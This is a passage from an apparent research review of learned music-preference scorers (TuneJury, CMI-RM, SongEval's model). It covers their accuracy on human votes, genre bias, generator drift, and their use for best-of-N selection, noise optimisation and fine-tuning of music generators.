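*SongEval* (2025) contains more than 140 hours of whole songs in English and Chinese. Its raters judged coherence, memorability, the naturalness of the singing, the clarity of the structure and overall musicality. They used a five-point scale, and most of the songs are AI-generated, according to *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026). The TuneJury team made pairs from these ratings by matching songs whose average scores differed by at least half a point.

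### CMI-RM: machine labels first, then people

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model for prompts that can combine a description with lyrics or a reference recording. Few human judgements of such music existed, so in *CMI-RewardBench* they had Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts audio, compare about 130,000 pairs of clips on musicality and how well they matched the prompt.

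They ran every comparison twice, with the clips in opposite orders, because the order affected the verdict. The same set of clips won 52% of musicality comparisons when they came first and 59% when they came second. They kept the roughly 110,000 pairs on which both runs agreed.

They also had 31 annotators judge 4,027 pairs of clips, with separate questions about musicality and how well the clips followed the prompt. The typical clip lasted 30 seconds, but annotators typically listened for only 13.5. Two annotators who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time on musicality and 69% on prompt-following.

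CMI-RM uses a frozen network called MuQ-MuLan to turn the clip and each part of the prompt into lists of numbers. A smaller trainable network combines these into two scores, one for musicality and one for how well the clip matches the prompt. Ma and colleagues trained this smaller network first on the machine labels and then on 6,647 human judgements, including ratings from another collection.

CMI-RewardBench treated each machine label as 90% certain instead of 100%. In a test that used only the paper's own annotators' choices in the second stage, CMI-RM predicted 75.0% of musicality choices without machine labels, 75.2% with labels at full certainty, and 77.8% with labels at 90%.

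CMI-RM also predicted people's choices better than Qwen3-Omni, the model that labelled its data. A version trained only on those labels matched people's musicality choices 71% of the time, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Omni. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts probably removed many errors, and some of the remaining errors would have cancelled out over so many pairs.

### Does musicality matter more than the prompt?

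Music Arena records one overall vote, so Ma and colleagues used CMI-RM's two scores to estimate what visitors cared about. They fitted this formula to 1,340 votes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(1.23 × musicality gap + 0.20 × match gap + 0.06)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and each gap is A's score minus B's. If one track scores one point higher on musicality and the other scores one point higher on the match, the more musical track has about a 74% chance of winning. Ma and colleagues conclude that musicality has an "overwhelmingly dominant influence".

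The evidence supports a weaker claim. The musicality score alone picks the winner 73.4% of the time, but the match score alone does so 69.7% of the time. The two scores correlate at about 0.85, so they carry much of the same information, and a regression can give most of the weight to whichever predicts slightly better. CMI-RM also predicts people's ratings of the match less accurately than their ratings of musicality, which would reduce the weight on the match even if visitors cared about both equally.

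MusicRL's results are consistent with this, since a closer text match barely predicted its users' choices. Musicality probably matters more than text match in these votes, but how much more is uncertain.

### How TuneJury scores a clip

TuneJury uses two existing, frozen networks. CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, turns the audio into 512 numbers and the prompt into another 512. MERT, a network trained on music, turns the audio into 1,024 more. If there is no prompt, TuneJury uses zeros for the prompt's 512 numbers.

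A small scoring network with four hidden layers turns all 2,048 numbers into a single score. Kim and colleagues trained only this network, which has 2.8 million weights, about a tenth as many as the trainable part of CMI-RM. They used the Bradley–Terry loss on 17,554 pairs from the four collections, 71% of them from AIME. They computed the frozen networks' outputs once and stored them, so a full training run takes about ten minutes on one graphics card.

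### What 71% accuracy means

On 2,035 pairs held back from training, TuneJury picked the preferred clip 71% of the time. It was right on 91% of the SongEval pairs, which the half-point rule had made easy, and on 67% of the AIME pairs. Without the SongEval pairs, its overall accuracy would be 68%.

The gap between two scores helps show how far to trust TuneJury's verdict. TuneJury was right 46% of the time when the gap was below 0.13, no better than guessing, and 97% of the time when it was above 2.64. Removing the prompt hardly affected accuracy. It changed 169 verdicts, of which 89 had been right with the prompt and 80 were right without it.

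To see how well people do at the same task, two of TuneJury's developers each judged 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the visitors' votes. They agreed with the votes on 19 and 21 pairs, or 63% and 70%. TuneJury agreed with 72% of the 1,340 votes those pairs came from.

Kim and colleagues call this a check on the "human ceiling", but acknowledge that 30 pairs are too few for a precise figure. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points. Even if two people agree only 67% of the time, a perfect score could match up to 79% of votes. The two developers agreed on 26 of the 30 pairs. This may be because they listened for similar things, while the visitors knew what they had wanted from their own prompts.

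Kim and colleagues also compared TuneJury with other open scorers:

| Scorer | Human judgements used in training | Music Arena votes | Musicality choices of CMI-RM's annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval's own model | Ratings of 2,399 songs | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| CMI-RM | 6,647 pairs and ratings | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| TuneJury | 17,554 pairs | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | Ratings of about 97,000 clips | 67.4% | 71.6% |

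CMI-RM has an advantage in the last column because it was trained on other choices by the same annotators. The top three are close on Music Arena, although SongEval's model was trained on only a few thousand songs. Its audio network may help. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLAP and MERT with MuQ-MuLan, a relative of that network, accuracy on the annotators' choices rose from 73.8% to 76.8% with the same training data. (Both versions left out the Music Arena votes.)

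### Real recordings and unusual genres

TuneJury underrates real music. In one test set of 100 real recordings and 100 clips from each of four generators, people gave the real recordings the highest average rating for musicality, but TuneJury ranked them third, below two versions of MusicGen.

Kim and colleagues point out that only AIME compares real recordings with generated ones, and that its real recordings are mostly amateur. Those recordings won 59% of their comparisons, while two versions of Suno, a commercial song generator, won 67% to 69%. The votes may also reflect tastes in genre or instruments that a musicality rating leaves out.

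Kim and colleagues scored 106,401 tracks from the Free Music Archive, and more than a tenth came out below −2.5. Ten seconds of silence scores higher, at −1.05.

Scores also differ greatly by genre. In another catalogue of real music, tracks tagged as happy, folk or jazz scored about 2 points higher than industrial or experimental ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point gap means 88% of people would prefer the higher-scoring track. Ma and colleagues report a similar bias in CMI-RM, which tends to score classical, jazz and pop above electronic and experimental music. A developer who filtered training data with either model could lose much of the unconventional music, just as users of the LAION predictor risk losing unconventional art.

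### New generators need new votes

TuneJury's accuracy fell to 54% on Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, and CMI-RM's fell to 56%. Four of the 11 generators in those votes were missing from TuneJury's training data. It overrated one of them, a version of ACE-Step, and badly underrated MusicGen Medium.

Kim and colleagues correct this by subtracting an offset for each generator:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((score of A − offset for A's generator) − (score of B − offset for B's generator))

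They set the offset of one familiar generator to zero and fit the others to new votes. Ten votes raised accuracy on this test's pairs from 55% to 57%, the same gain as retraining TuneJury with 250 extra votes. About 100 votes raised accuracy by 5 points.

The correction didn't carry over to the next month. TuneJury was right on 64% of the April votes without correction and 61% with offsets fitted to 30 earlier votes. Even offsets fitted to April's own votes brought no clear gain. The problem is general enough that *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) included a test with songs from six generators absent from the training data.

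Offsets make comparisons between generators fairer, but they can't improve TuneJury as a reward for tuning a single generator or choosing among its clips. Two clips from the same generator have the same offset, which cancels out of the formula, so comparing them still depends on the original score.

### Picking the best of 32 clips

Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury in three ways, starting with best-of-N selection. Four generators made up to 32 instrumental clips for each of 100 prompts, and TuneJury picked one. These are the average scores of the chosen clips:

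| Generator | 1 clip | 4 clips | 8 clips | 32 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | 0.39 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| MusicGen Medium | 0.31 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| ACE-Step | −0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| AudioLDM 2 | −0.82 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The score had to rise, because the same score chose the clips. But the gains shrink quickly. Doubling from four clips to eight added between 0.18 and 0.29 points, while doubling from 16 to 32 added only 0.06 to 0.14. MusicGen Large's total gain of 0.98 implies that about 73% of people would prefer the chosen clip to an ordinary one, but Kim and colleagues didn't check this with listeners.

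Ma and colleagues did run a listening test of best-of-N selection, using CMI-RM and 50 prompts. For MusicGen Small, listeners preferred the best of ten clips to the best of three, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. For Stable Audio Open Small, another open generator, increasing the number of clips from one to three or from three to ten made no clear difference. Listeners still preferred real recordings to the selected clips from either generator.

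### Adjusting the starting noise

In the second test, Kim and colleagues left the generators unchanged and optimised their starting noise, much as Hwang and colleagues did for images. In each of five rounds, the generator made a clip in eight denoising steps, TuneJury scored it, and the program used the score's gradient to adjust the noise.

They also measured how far the results were from 706 real recordings. They grouped clips by their MERT embeddings and compared how the generated and real clips were distributed across the groups. A distance of zero means the two distributions are the same. They used CLAP to measure how well the clips matched their prompts.

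| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Match with the prompt | Prompts with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 | 100 of 100 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 | 19 of 30 |

TangoFlux started with a low score and improved on every measure. Stable Audio Open Small started higher and gained less, and its output became less like real music. Kim and colleagues see the second result as reward exploitation, their term for reward hacking.

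The distance measure may be too unstable to support that. In the best-of-N test, MusicGen Large's distance rose from 0.77 with a single clip to 1.25 when TuneJury picked the better of two. The same unchanged generator made both clips, so choosing between them should hardly have moved its output away from real music. The increase is about as large as the one for Stable Audio Open Small, whose distance was computed from only 30 clips.

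TangoFlux's improvement is much larger, but the checks on it aren't independent of the reward, because CLAP and MERT supply both TuneJury's inputs and the two side measures. Noise that exploits a weakness in either network could improve both the score and the checks without making the music better.

### Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring clips

The third test changed the generator itself. FluxAudio-S, a small open generator, made nine clips for each of 100 prompts. Kim and colleagues then trained it on only the 90 clips with the highest TuneJury scores out of all 900. They tried three update sizes, then repeated the process twice more with the smallest.

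| Training | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Prompts with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.26 | 1.76 | – |
| One round, small updates | −0.10 | 2.05 | 67 of 100 |
| One round, medium updates | 0.11 | 2.04 | 73 of 100 |
| One round, large updates | 0.15 | 2.43 | 75 of 100 |
| Two rounds, small updates | −0.22 | 2.59 | 48 of 100 |
| Three rounds, small updates | −0.43 | 2.74 | 41 of 100 |

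One round raised the score but also increased the distance from real music. Further rounds made both worse, and after three the score was below its starting value. Because the score fell too, this isn't over-optimisation in the usual sense. Kim and colleagues suggest that each round narrows what the generator produces, leaving a poorer set of clips to choose from in the next. They recommend a single round with medium updates.

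The same 100 prompts were used to make the training clips and to test the result, so some of the gain might not carry over to new prompts.

### Does drift show that the score measures taste?

Kim and colleagues argue that this drift is evidence in TuneJury's favour, because its score wouldn't consistently rise while the music moved away from real recordings if it were meaningless or merely copied the distance measure. They conclude that TuneJury captures a real but imperfect preference signal.

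Drift is poor evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Optimising almost any score that leaves out realism can move outputs away from real examples. File size does not measure taste, for example, but when Black and colleagues rewarded large image files, the outputs eventually became pure noise.

The repeated rounds also suggest that the drift doesn't depend on a rising score, because distance kept growing in the second and third rounds while the score fell. Training a generator repeatedly on its own clips might be enough to cause the drift. Fine-tuning on 90 randomly chosen clips could test that, but Kim and colleagues didn't do this.

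TuneJury's accuracy on votes it hadn't been trained on is better evidence. Other checks suggest that it detects more than clean sound. Playing eight real clips backwards lowered their average score from −0.10 to −0.74. Scores also correlated with play counts among the Free Music Archive tracks (0.285), though play counts partly reflect early luck.

None of this shows that people prefer music optimised for the score. Kim and colleagues published audio examples from all three tests but didn't have listeners compare the optimised clips with the originals.

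### Song generators tuned on preferences

Some developers of full-song generators have trained directly on human choices. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that makes songs up to five and a half minutes long. Music experts ranked four versions of a song for each of about 2,000 combinations of description and lyrics. The developers then used the two versions with the largest preference gap in each group for DPO. This gave them less than 1% as many pairs as MusicRL had, but experts clearly preferred one version in each pair.

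They used an automatic musicality score only at an earlier stage, to select songs for fine-tuning. They ranked songs within each genre so that the genres with the most music wouldn't dominate. This also limits the effect of any genre bias in the score.

The finished generator reached an Elo rating of 1105 in blind votes on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, behind only Suno V5.5 and another commercial generator, Mureka. (This leaderboard is also called Music Arena, but it is separate from the website described above.) The ranking was preliminary, and it covers the whole system, which was trained on more than 100 million songs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

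*WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes three separate reward models, for musicality, lyric accuracy and match with the prompt. Each was trained on people's choices about that quality alone, and the developers used them with both DPO and a gradient method. DiffRhythm+, a 2025 song generator, instead combines DPO with scores from SongEval and Audiobox Aesthetics, as Herremans and Roy describe. Using existing scores avoids collecting new judgements but carries over the scores' biases.

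Commercial services could collect far more choices than any of these projects. When they launched Music Arena, Kim and colleagues noted that the companies behind them may learn preferences from how people use their products, but typically don't publish the data. Researchers mostly study Suno by generating songs with it and comparing them with other systems' songs. Its high rank shows that listeners like its songs, but not whether Suno trained on its users' choices or used a reward model.
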